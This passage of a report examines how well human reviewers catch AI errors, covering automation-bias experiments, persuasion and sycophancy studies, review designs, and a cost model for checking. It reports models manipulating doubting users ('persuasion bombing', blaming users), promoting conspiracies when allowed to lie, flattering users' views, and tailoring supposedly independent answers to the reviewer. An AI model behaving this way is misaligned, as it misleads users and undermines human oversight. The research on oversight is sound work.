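This limit matters more with language models than with most sources of error. A clerk's mistake, such as an extra zero, often looks strange. A model generates likely text, so when it lacks a growth rate, it will tend to supply a typical one. Other checks then remove more of the errors that look odd than of those that look normal. Suppose 40 of 100 errors look odd to an expert and 60 look normal. If better models and guardrails remove 30 of the odd errors and 15 of the normal ones, 55 remain, of which 10 look odd. The share that a plausibility check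 could find has fallen from 40% to 18%.

Plausibility is harder to judge for a reviewer who doesn't know the subject, because she has no expectation to compare the output with. She may not know, for example, that revenue of £1.6 million per employee is implausible for a pump maker but quite possible for an oil trader. Karen Feigh, an engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, writes in the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (2026) that checking is harder when AI helps people produce work they could not evaluate themselves.

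A newcomer can get a rough expectation for revenue by looking up two comparable companies, but it is much harder to look up whether an argument about welfare law makes sense. That kind of output needs a reviewer who knows the field, or full verification.

### Asking the model to defend its answer

When a figure looks wrong, the easiest response is to ask the model about it in the same chat. Auditors face a similar temptation, since a company's managers can usually explain an odd number. The auditing standard requires auditors to ask management and also to obtain evidence relevant to the reply, as does Australia's version, AUASB's *ASA 520 Analytical Procedures* (2020).

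Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's answers only by questioning it. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that 72 Boston Consulting Group staff did this while deciding which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Stackpole (2026) gives a sample of 244 in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, probably the larger group that the 72 came from. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies.

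The consultants checked facts, pointed out flaws and disagreed. GPT-4 first responded with more statistics and analysis supporting its original recommendation. When they pressed further, it apologised, praised their judgement and promised to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. If they still objected, it combined a wider range of appeals to its credibility, logic and rapport with the user. Some replies shifted the blame to the user, as in "it seems you did not provide any financial data". The researchers call this pattern of responses "persuasion bombing".

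Downes (2026), an education researcher, objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a single correct answer. If it didn't, a model that kept to its recommendation was not necessarily repeating an error. Walsh also doesn't report how often the replies changed a consultant's mind. The study is better evidence of how one model responded to doubt than of how much harm its responses did.

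Newer models are, if anything, more persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers, champion debaters and others in experiments with 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, apparently because they could supply more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length. A reviewer who asks a model "Are you sure?" may get a dozen new figures in a few seconds and have to check those too.

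Being convinced by an answer is also poor evidence that it is true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with models told to argue for or against it. Models allowed to lie could raise belief as well as lower it, and people rated those that promoted the theory as more informative than those that argued against it. Telling the models to use only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracies, so a similar instruction may be worth adding to an office prompt. In both sets of experiments, the models were told to persuade people, which an office assistant normally isn't.

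A model can also give in too easily when challenged. In *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*, Ferrazzi and Smith cite Anthropic research showing that assistants can favour a user's opinion over a more truthful answer. A reviewer therefore learns little from whether the model defends or abandons an answer. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are wrong and that, when challenged, it stands by 80% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. Then 18% of the answers it stands by are wrong, only slightly below the original 20%, and 73% of the answers it abandons were right.

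Asking a model to defend its answer is not a check. Asking it where the evidence is can be useful if the reviewer then opens the source. For the Brackwater brief, asking "Which page of the accounts gives the revenue?" would lead her to the £38.4 million, while asking "Are you confident about the revenue?" might only produce an argument that demand for pumps is strong.

### From suspecting a fault to fixing it

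Checking the evidence helps only if the reviewer chooses the right evidence and understands it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) followed 36 people who each supervised an AI agent on six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks and failed a set of basic tests in another third. In the remaining tasks, the code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. The participants knew the tests covered only basic functions.

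One task was to calculate a customer's bill, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal it, nor would testing a cancelled charge, although that test sounds relevant.

The table follows the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results.

| Stage | Tasks that reached it | Lost since the previous stage |
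|---|---|---|
| The code had a silent defect | 71 | – |
| The participant checked something beyond the basic tests | 65 | 6 |
| The checks addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 | 25 |
| The checks produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 | 5 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 | 4 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28 of 71, or 39%. By far the most common reason defects went unfixed was that checks were too general, such as asking the agent to "check" its code. In five cases, participants had evidence of the defect on the screen but didn't realise what it meant.

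After three tasks, the participants saw how their solutions had done, then completed three more. They did extra checking about as often in the second round (91% of silent-defect tasks) as in the first (92%), but the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. The share of tasks with a check aimed at a relevant risk rose from 50% to 63%, and the share with evidence of the defect rose from 42% to 57%, though both increases could be due to chance. The clearest improvement was in recognising the defect, which rose from 31% to 54%. People who had the evidence in front of them missed its meaning in 4 of 15 cases in the first round and 1 of 20 in the second. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but more frequent checking can't.

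Participants' confidence barely helped distinguish good reviews from bad ones. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Knowledge of the subject mattered more. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although those groups had only six and seven people. Frequent users of AI agents did no better than others.

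A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after code that failed the tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. Just six people had that sequence, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

These results all come from short exercises with planted defects, and people fixed anywhere from 8% of the defects on one task to 75% on another. Office documents also rarely come with a complete list of requirements. Even so, the results suggest a better sign-off form. Reviewers would have ticked a box marked "Reviewed" for 65 of the 71 tasks. A form with fields for the requirement tested, the expected result and the actual result would show that someone had tested a cancelled charge but never a refund.

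## How often human reviewers catch AI errors, and what helps

Programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 39% of the silent defects. Results from other studies vary too much for a single figure to describe human review. More useful evidence comes from experiments that change one factor, such as whether the AI's advice is wrong, who supposedly gave it, or when the reviewer sees it.

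### Physicians who received wrong advice

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested the effect of wrong advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases for a randomly chosen half of the physicians. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

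Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning across all six cases. Those who received the planted errors scored 73.3% on the same cases. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the difference on the other three was about 28 points.

The 14-point gap may not all be harm from wrong recommendations. Correct recommendations probably helped the physicians who received them, and the trial had no group working without AI to show how much. Other research does suggest that wrong advice causes harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy well below the level people reached unaided.

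Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

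Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued in response to Qazi's trial that any wrong advice has this effect. A confident colleague might mislead a physician just as easily. Researchers could test this by giving another group the same planted errors and attributing them to a human colleague. If scores fell equally far, the problem would be how physicians use second opinions in general, and warnings specific to AI would not address the cause. If scores fell further with the AI label, physicians would be treating AI advice less critically than human advice.

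### The same mistake from a colleague or an AI

An experiment in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) showed each of 1,339 teachers in Greece one student exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others read that an AI system had. The exercise had five answers, and a list showed which were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the suggested mark was three points too harsh. Others saw one correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the mark was three points too lenient.

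Each teacher then gave their own mark. The table shows how far these marks were from the fair one on average. A teacher who kept the suggested 5 would be three points away.

| | Colleague's mark | AI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested mark too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Suggested mark too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the suggestion was too harsh, the AI label increased the distance by 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjustment for differences between the teachers. Without this adjustment, the difference was 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the suggestion was too lenient, the label had no statistically significant effect, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of similar size.

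The results give Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu considerable support. Even when teachers were told a colleague had suggested the mark, they ended up 1.4 to 1.9 points from the fair mark on an exercise that only required counting correct answers. The AI label made a smaller difference, and only for harsh marks. However, every group saw a suggested mark, so some of the distance may come from teachers giving credit for effort or having other views about marking.

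It is uncertain why harshness matters. Megalokonomou told Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that "when it's being strict, people read that as competence". But teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both cases, though the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh. They gave these ratings only after marking the exercise.

The AI label had the clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. The differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain, but a company should not assume that its most enthusiastic AI users will be its best reviewers.

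### When AI help reduces the number of corrections

These experiments used planted errors, but *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that models had got wrong on their own. In the study, published in October, 416 online raters made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions. Many related to AI safety, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous or whether a model was being deceptive. Three people answered each question under each of three conditions, and the most common answer counted as the group's.

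In one condition, the raters worked unaided. In another, Anthropic's Sonnet model suggested up to three answers, each with a short reason, and the raters chose the final answer. The groups were right 62.5% of the time unaided and 61.7% with the suggestions. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% unaided to 20.6% with the suggestions. They did better with the suggestions on the questions Sonnet got right, which almost made up for that drop.

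| Correct group answers per 1,000 questions | Sonnet wrong (347 questions) | Sonnet right (653 questions) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 127 | 498 | 625 |
| With Sonnet's suggestions | 71 | 546 | 617 |

The suggestions added 48 correct answers on questions Sonnet got right and removed 56 on questions it got wrong. The 56 lost corrections matter more for human oversight, because the organisation could have had the 48 correct answers by using Sonnet alone.

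The raters didn't know which suggestion Sonnet preferred, and the suggestions appeared in random order. But when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another suggestion was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time in a test of detecting deception and 16% in a test about emotional conversations. Picking at random from three suggestions would have succeeded 33% of the time. The wrong answer Sonnet preferred seems to have looked more convincing to people too.

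In the third condition, Google's Gemini split each question into smaller tasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the raters. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but the groups corrected 21.8% of Gemini's errors, down from 36.2% unaided. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini had filled in 96% of the smaller tasks, so the raters mostly reviewed its answers.

These comparisons between conditions do not prove causal effects. Sonnet and Gemini had no web search when they helped the raters, but the versions used for comparison could search on two of the eight question sets. On one of those two sets, the groups' accuracy was 26 points lower with Sonnet's suggestions, and worse advice may partly explain the difference.

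People with AI help approved more plans, both safe and unsafe, so their accuracy rose on safe plans and fell on unsafe ones. Unaided groups correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans from AI agents, compared with 81.2% for groups with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% for groups with Gemini's help.

### Choosing between the person and the model

A company could instead let people answer unaided and then use either their answer or the model's, whichever was given with more confidence. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions, and the unaided groups were right on another 12.7% that Sonnet got wrong. Choosing the right answer whenever either had it would give 78.0% accuracy.

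Shi and colleagues tested this in 260 combinations of question sets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even with the selection rule that turned out best for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person or the model alone. People and models made different mistakes, but their confidence wasn't a good enough guide to whose answer was wrong. Sonnet's stated confidence separated its right and wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73, while agreement among the three raters separated the raters' right and wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.64.

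Adding a person to a model had more potential for improvement than adding a second model. The errors of people and models had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini. So human reviewers can catch errors that an AI reviewer would miss, but an organisation needs a better way than confidence to decide when to use the human's answer.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Rare errors are easier to miss. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched simulated baggage for targets. When the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and airport security staff show the same effect.

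If reading documents works similarly, reviewers will miss a larger share of errors as models improve. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and the share of errors its reviewers miss doubles from 20% to 40%. Among 1,000 outputs, the number of missed errors falls from 20 to 4, but it would have fallen to 2 if the reviewers had stayed as alert. Most experiments on AI advice use error rates far higher than 1%. In Qazi's trial, for example, half of the physicians' cases had planted errors, so the physicians may have been more alert than people who see one error a week.

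Reviewers miss errors partly because their attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that were either rare or common, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. A reviewer who has read 50 correct invoices in a row may look at the next one without checking it.

Effort also affects whether people catch AI errors. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of a check against its benefit, although not always consciously. They asked people to find the exit of a maze with suggestions from a simulated AI. Participants followed wrong suggestions more often when the maze was harder, and less often when a correct answer paid more. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*,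 Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) report an online fact-checking experiment in which they found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction.

This suggests that a heavy workload makes review worse, since each check takes time the reviewer needs for the next item. The inference is reasonable, but participants in these experiments didn't work through a day's queue of real work, so the results don't show how large the effect is.

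Fluent writing may also make wrong answers more convincing. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but says the studies it reviewed did not test it directly. A direct test would give people the same wrong answer in polished and clumsy versions.

People can also trust AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real consultations, compared physicians' notes with and without a chatbot's help and found no sign that physicians had copied its content. The comparison did not measure whether they would have noticed a mistake.

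Surveys suggest that office workers often check AI output very little. Two-thirds of the AI users in the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey had relied on output without evaluating it. Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. These are correlations in self-reported data, so they don't show that trusting AI makes people think less. Some of the tasks may also have needed little thought.

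### Warnings and confidence signals

Randomised trials with generative AI have tested two remedies: showing reviewers a confidence signal, and having them decide before they see the model's answer. The evidence for making checks easier or planting known errors comes mainly from older or simulated systems, and there is little direct evidence about training reviewers.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested confidence signals in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave six cases to 72 physicians with AI training, along with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. A randomly chosen half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation.

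According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three models rated their confidence in the recommendation, and their average rating determined the colour of the light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 80% and the three models gave ratings of 90%, 75% and 60%, the average would be 75% and the light would be red.

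Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations, though the effect could be anything from slight to large (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The published average combines cases with and without errors, so it doesn't show how many more errors the physicians caught.

The physicians may have scored higher because the signals made them more careful or because they used the traffic light to decide where to look. If most of the improvement came from the light, it would help less with mistakes that the models share, and one of the three models was GPT-5.1, which had also written the original recommendations. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones, so an office should first test such a signal on its own past mistakes.

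### Deciding before seeing the model's answer

Reviewers who decide before seeing the model's answer have something to compare it with. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this design and two similar ones with 199 online participants and a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants looked at a picture of a meal and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick, automatic decisions.

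The table shows how people chose the ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong.

| | Right answer | Followed the AI | Made a different mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – | 51% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 64% | 27% |
| One of the three forcing designs | 27% | 48% | 26% |

The forcing designs reduced the damage, but people using them still did much worse than people without AI. Across all the questions, people got 57% of ingredients right with the designs and 56% when the suggestion appeared immediately. People who think harder about AI advice may also reject more of the good advice. The three designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short delay.

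When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the same problem for AI-assisted writing and warns that too much disruption can reduce performance. Reviewers may also get around a step they dislike, for example by typing a placeholder into the box for their own decision.

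*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) found no clear benefit from having physicians decide before seeing the AI's analysis. In the trial, 70 US physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw its analysis first, and the other submitted their own answers before seeing it. Both groups then received a summary of where they and the AI agreed and disagreed.

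Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who decided first scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the analysis. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, but physicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, a statistically significant difference.

This doesn't contradict Buçinca and colleagues. GPT-4 alone scored about as well as or better than the physicians using it, so following it usually made sense, and the trial didn't test whether they would catch planted errors. Deciding first is most useful when a particular mistake would be serious and the reviewer knows something the model doesn't, as the home insurer's claims handler may.

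Everett and colleagues also found signs that the AI adapted its supposedly independent list of diagnoses to the physician's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had answered first, but in only 3% when the AI had. An organisation that wants two independent opinions should therefore record the person's decision where the model can't see it.

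### Making checks easier

If people skip checks because checking takes too much effort, making it easier should help. In the maze experiments, some participants saw only the AI's suggested exit, and others also saw its route highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so checking it was much quicker than solving the maze. The highlighted route made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but only in the hardest mazes (50 by 50 squares). In easier ones, people could solve the maze themselves with little extra effort.

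People also followed wrong suggestions less often when the format of the explanation made it easy to check. A highlighted line shows the error at once, while a written list of directions such as "left, up, right" takes more work to compare with the maze.

Unlike most explanations from language models, the maze explanations always revealed the error. A model can give a persuasive reason for a wrong answer without revealing what is wrong with it. The raters in the study by Shi and colleagues received a short reason with every suggestion and still corrected fewer of Sonnet's errors. In an older medical study reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians who received predictions from a biased AI were right 61.7% of the time. Explanations raised this to 63.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

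Making the evidence easier to check is therefore better than asking the model for a longer argument. A lease summary, for example, could show the original clause beside each date. Shi and colleagues also suggest showing the evidence without the AI's verdict, citing an earlier study in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw only its search results and evidence. An office could try this by highlighting the relevant clauses and letting the reviewer work out the notice period before seeing the model's answer.

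### Planting known errors

A manager can't tell from a log of approvals whether reviewers are alert, because approvals look the same whether or not anyone read the document. The manager can measure this by planting known errors. Suppose a company plants 40 errors among 4,000 outputs and its reviewers find 26, or 65%. In the same period they find 39 real errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate, there were about 60 real errors and the reviewers missed about 21.

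These are rough estimates. With 40 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 78%, so between about 11 and 39 errors could have escaped. The planted errors also need to be as hard to find as real ones, which is difficult to arrange. The company must keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that reviewers miss before the work goes out.

There is less support for planting errors to keep people alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets. Neither making people answer more slowly nor having two people search together helped. The only method that worked was including short periods in which targets were common and people learned whether they had found them, but it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found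 that inserting known targets did not improve detection compared with having two people screen the images.

All of this research involved searching images. A company could adapt the successful method by starting each review session with ten short documents, half of them faulty, and showing the reviewer the answers before the real work begins. It should then check whether reviewers catch more errors and also send back more work that has no errors.

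### Training reviewers

Many organisations respond to weak review by giving staff a course on the limits of AI. The physicians in Qazi's first trial had taken a 20-hour course of this kind, yet wrong AI recommendations still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so it can't show whether the training helped. Buçinca and colleagues write that in medicine, steps taken at the moment of decision, such as checklists, have improved diagnoses more than teaching about bias in advance.

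The content of the training probably matters. Megalokonomou told Monash Business School that people need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail, and that telling them AI can be wrong is not enough. She and her colleagues are developing such training for teachers. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot with medical students that combined a lecture with diagnostic practice using an AI chatbot.

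Programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed more defects after learning which of their solutions had failed. Every participant got this feedback, however, so practice may explain part of the improvement. An employer could separate the effect of feedback from that of practice by showing only half of its reviewers which planted errors they had missed, then comparing how many errors each half catches in the next batch.

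## Deciding how much to check

A company has to decide how long reviewers should spend on each output. Each extra minute of checking catches fewer errors than the last, and at some point it costs more than the errors it catches would have. Lijo (2026) works out where that point is in *Counting the Bandages*.

### When another minute stops paying

Lijo, an independent researcher, counts every cost in minutes of somebody's working time:

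- *q* is the error rate, the share of drafts that contain an error.
- *V* is the time the reviewer spends checking a draft.
- *k* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there.
- *R* is the time it takes to repair an error once the reviewer has found it.
- *c* is the cost of an escaped error, meaning the time someone later spends dealing with it.

The calculation assumes a steady search, in which each minute finds the same fraction of the errors still left. After *V* minutes, the reviewer has found a share 1 − e^(−V/k) of them. If *k* is 5 minutes, that is 63% after 5 minutes and 86% after 10. The average cost of a draft is then

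V + q × (share found × R + share missed × c)

Finding an error saves c − R minutes. In the first minute the chance of finding one is about q/k, so that minute saves about q(c − R)/k. It is worth spending only if the error rate is above

q₀ = k/(c − R)

Above this threshold, the best checking time is

V = k ln(q/q₀)

Suppose an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, but 600 to fix if the reviewer misses it. The threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the reviewer should spend 5 × ln(0.10/0.0085), or about 12 minutes, on each draft.

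| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts | Total cost per draft | Cost with no checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | None | 5 | 3 min | 3 min |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 8.5 | 5.9 min | 6 min |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 8.5 | 9.5 min | 12 min |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 8.5 | 18.3 min | 60 min |
| 20% | 15.8 min | 8.5 | 22.8 min | 120 min |

### Two surprising results

As long as a model's error rate is above 0.85%, a reviewer following the formula spends less time on better drafts, so the same number of errors reach the client whatever the error rate. Replacing a model that errs in 10% of drafts with one that errs in 2% saves the reviewer eight minutes a draft but doesn't reduce the errors the client receives. A better model reduces them only once its error rate falls below 0.85%, the threshold at which the reviewer stops checking.

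Making errors easier to find saves time and improves quality. If showing the source clause beside each figure cuts *k* from 5 minutes to 2, the threshold falls to 0.34%. At an error rate of 10%, the reviewer then needs 7 minutes instead of 12, and 3.4 errors per 1,000 drafts go undetected instead of 8.5.

A careless review can look surprisingly good. Suppose the reviewer believes the error rate is 1% when it is 10%. She checks each draft for less than a minute and makes fewer repairs, so she appears to save about 12 minutes per draft. But she misses 85 errors per 1,000 drafts, which adds an average of 46 minutes of later work per draft. Overall, her mistake adds about 33 minutes of work per draft, mostly for other people. Overestimating the error rate tenfold would add only 7 minutes, so a company that is unsure should assume the higher rate.

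Some companies can't estimate how long an escaped error takes to catch and undo, but they can calculate how long it would have to take to cancel the time a tool saves. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks, the break-even point is 18/0.03, or 600 minutes per error. Lijo applied this calculation to the Boston Consulting Group experiment. On the brand strategy task, consultants with GPT-4 finished about 7 minutes sooner but were wrong 14 percentage points more often. GPT-4 was therefore worth using on that task only if a wrong recommendation took less than about 49 minutes to catch and undo.

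### Where the assumptions fail

The formula accounts for only one error per draft, but a forty-page report may contain several, and fixing them can introduce new ones. A company could partly address this by applying the formula separately to each important claim or section.

Real searches may not be steady either. Lijo tried one pattern in which errors get harder to find as the search goes on and another in which they get easier. In both, the formula for the best checking time no longer held, and the share of escaped errors changed with the error rate. But in 11 of 12 comparisons, a reviewer who underestimated the error rate was still faster and let more errors through, while in the twelfth the underestimate made no difference.

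Errors that the reviewer wouldn't recognise however long she looked are a more serious problem. Suppose one error in five is of this kind. With the other figures unchanged, about 28 errors per 1,000 drafts go undetected at an error rate of 10%, and about 12 at a rate of 2%. A better model then does improve quality, because it makes fewer of the errors that the reviewer can't catch.

The reviewer also has to know the error rate, which varies between kinds of work and changes with each new model. As errors become rarer, people may also get worse at finding them. If that doubled *k* to 10 minutes, the threshold would rise to 1.7% and twice as many errors would go undetected.

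Finally, *c* is an average, so the formula treats a 1% chance of losing 60,000 minutes the same as a certain loss of 600. A company that could not survive the worst case should check more than the formula suggests.

### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested some of these predictions, but all the reviewers were AI models, so the results provide no direct evidence about people. Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted briefs with nine financial figures about three companies, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then reviewed the drafts. It could look up the figures one at a time, and its instructions set the time for each lookup at 3 minutes and the time lost to each missed error at 600. Nine lookups took 27 minutes, so a full check saved time on average when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts had an error.

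When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but less gradually than the formula predicts. In 96% of reviews, it looked up either nothing or all nine figures. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in about three-quarters of reviews. At 5%, it checked everything in just over half, and at 10% and above it always did.

Lijo also told the reviewer that 3% of drafts had an error when the true figure was 30%. Across 40 drafts, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per draft than when given the true rate, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Under the stated time estimates, the fewer lookups saved about 21 minutes per brief but caused 135 minutes of later work.

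Telling the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. Companies should therefore be careful about putting a vendor's accuracy figure in an AI reviewer's instructions.

### Stopping review and continuing audits

If the error rate is below the threshold, routine review costs more than it saves. But the company first needs evidence that the rate is that low. If the true rate were 0.85%, the chance of finding no errors in 352 randomly chosen drafts would be

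(1 − 0.0085)³⁵² ≈ 5%

If 352 consecutive audits find no errors, a reviewer can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85%. The number of error-free audits needed is roughly 3 divided by the threshold rate.

Even a good model can fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.4%, it has only about a 24% chance of getting through 352 audits without an error. A company could instead plan for about 560 audits and allow one error, which would support the same conclusion. The test also assumes that auditors catch every error. If they miss one in five, 352 clean results only show that the error rate is below about 1.06%.

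Lower stakes require fewer audits. In Lijo's experiment, confirming that the error rate was below the break-even rate of 4.5% would have required about 67 clean drafts, and Haiku produced 140 without an error of its own. Having Sonnet review Haiku's drafts cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and neither arrangement let any errors through. Lijo could tell that review added nothing only because a program had checked every brief against the companies' filings.

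After routine review stops, random audits show whether the error rate has changed. Suppose a company releases 1,000 unreviewed drafts a month and audits 50. If the error rate jumps to 5%, the audits have a 92% chance of finding at least one error that month. If it rises only to 2%, the chance is 64%. The sample has to be random so that it includes drafts the model was confident about. A new model or a new kind of task needs its own 352 audits.

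### Sorting the queue by risk and confidence

Few companies need to review every output the same way. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends giving each check to the simplest mechanism that can do it, such as using a fixed rule to check a sum. Jarmak also recommends widening an AI agent's authority one class of action at a time and always requiring approval for some actions.

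After fixed rules have checked the sums and dates, the home insurer could sort a day's work as shown in the table. The table assumes that errors take 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, and that staff time costs £1 a minute, so a wrong payment of £300 counts as 300 minutes of staff time. The error rates for coverage answers come from the insurer's test on 300 past questions, and the other figures are invented.

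| Output | Number | Error rate | Cost of an escaped error | Threshold | Review of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement of a claim | 200 | 1% | 30 min | 25% | Random audit only |
| Windscreen approval, 95% confidence or more | 120 | 1% | 300 min | 1.7% | Random audit only |
| Windscreen approval, lower confidence | 30 | 12% | 300 min | 1.7% | 10 min |
| Coverage answer, 95% confidence or more | 40 | 10% | 600 min | 0.85% | 12 min |
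| Coverage answer, lower confidence | 20 | 39% | 600 min | 0.85% | 19 min |
| Refusal of a claim | 8 | – | Depends on the customer | – | A handler decides |

Because the insurer has measured how often outputs in each confidence group are wrong, it can skip routine review of high-confidence windscreen approvals, but not of high-confidence coverage answers. For the least confident coverage answers, the handler should consider ignoring the draft. Checking and repairing it takes about 23 minutes on average and still misses some errors, so answering from scratch may be quicker.

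The reviews take about 19 hours a day, not counting refusals and audits. If the insurer had only 12 hours, it could cut five minutes from each review. That would nearly triple the number of escaped errors and add about 13 hours of later work. Skipping the 40 confident coverage answers would free up slightly more time but add about 37 hours of later work. When reviewers are short of time, a quick look at everything above the threshold can be better than dropping a whole group, although the formula may not hold for very short reviews.

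### Portugal's home-improvement claims

A Portuguese public programme decided what to review by comparing documents, without using a model's stated confidence. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes how the programme handled about 80,000 claims for energy-saving home improvements. Claims came with an average of eleven documents, and reviewers had to complete a checklist of more than 80 items.

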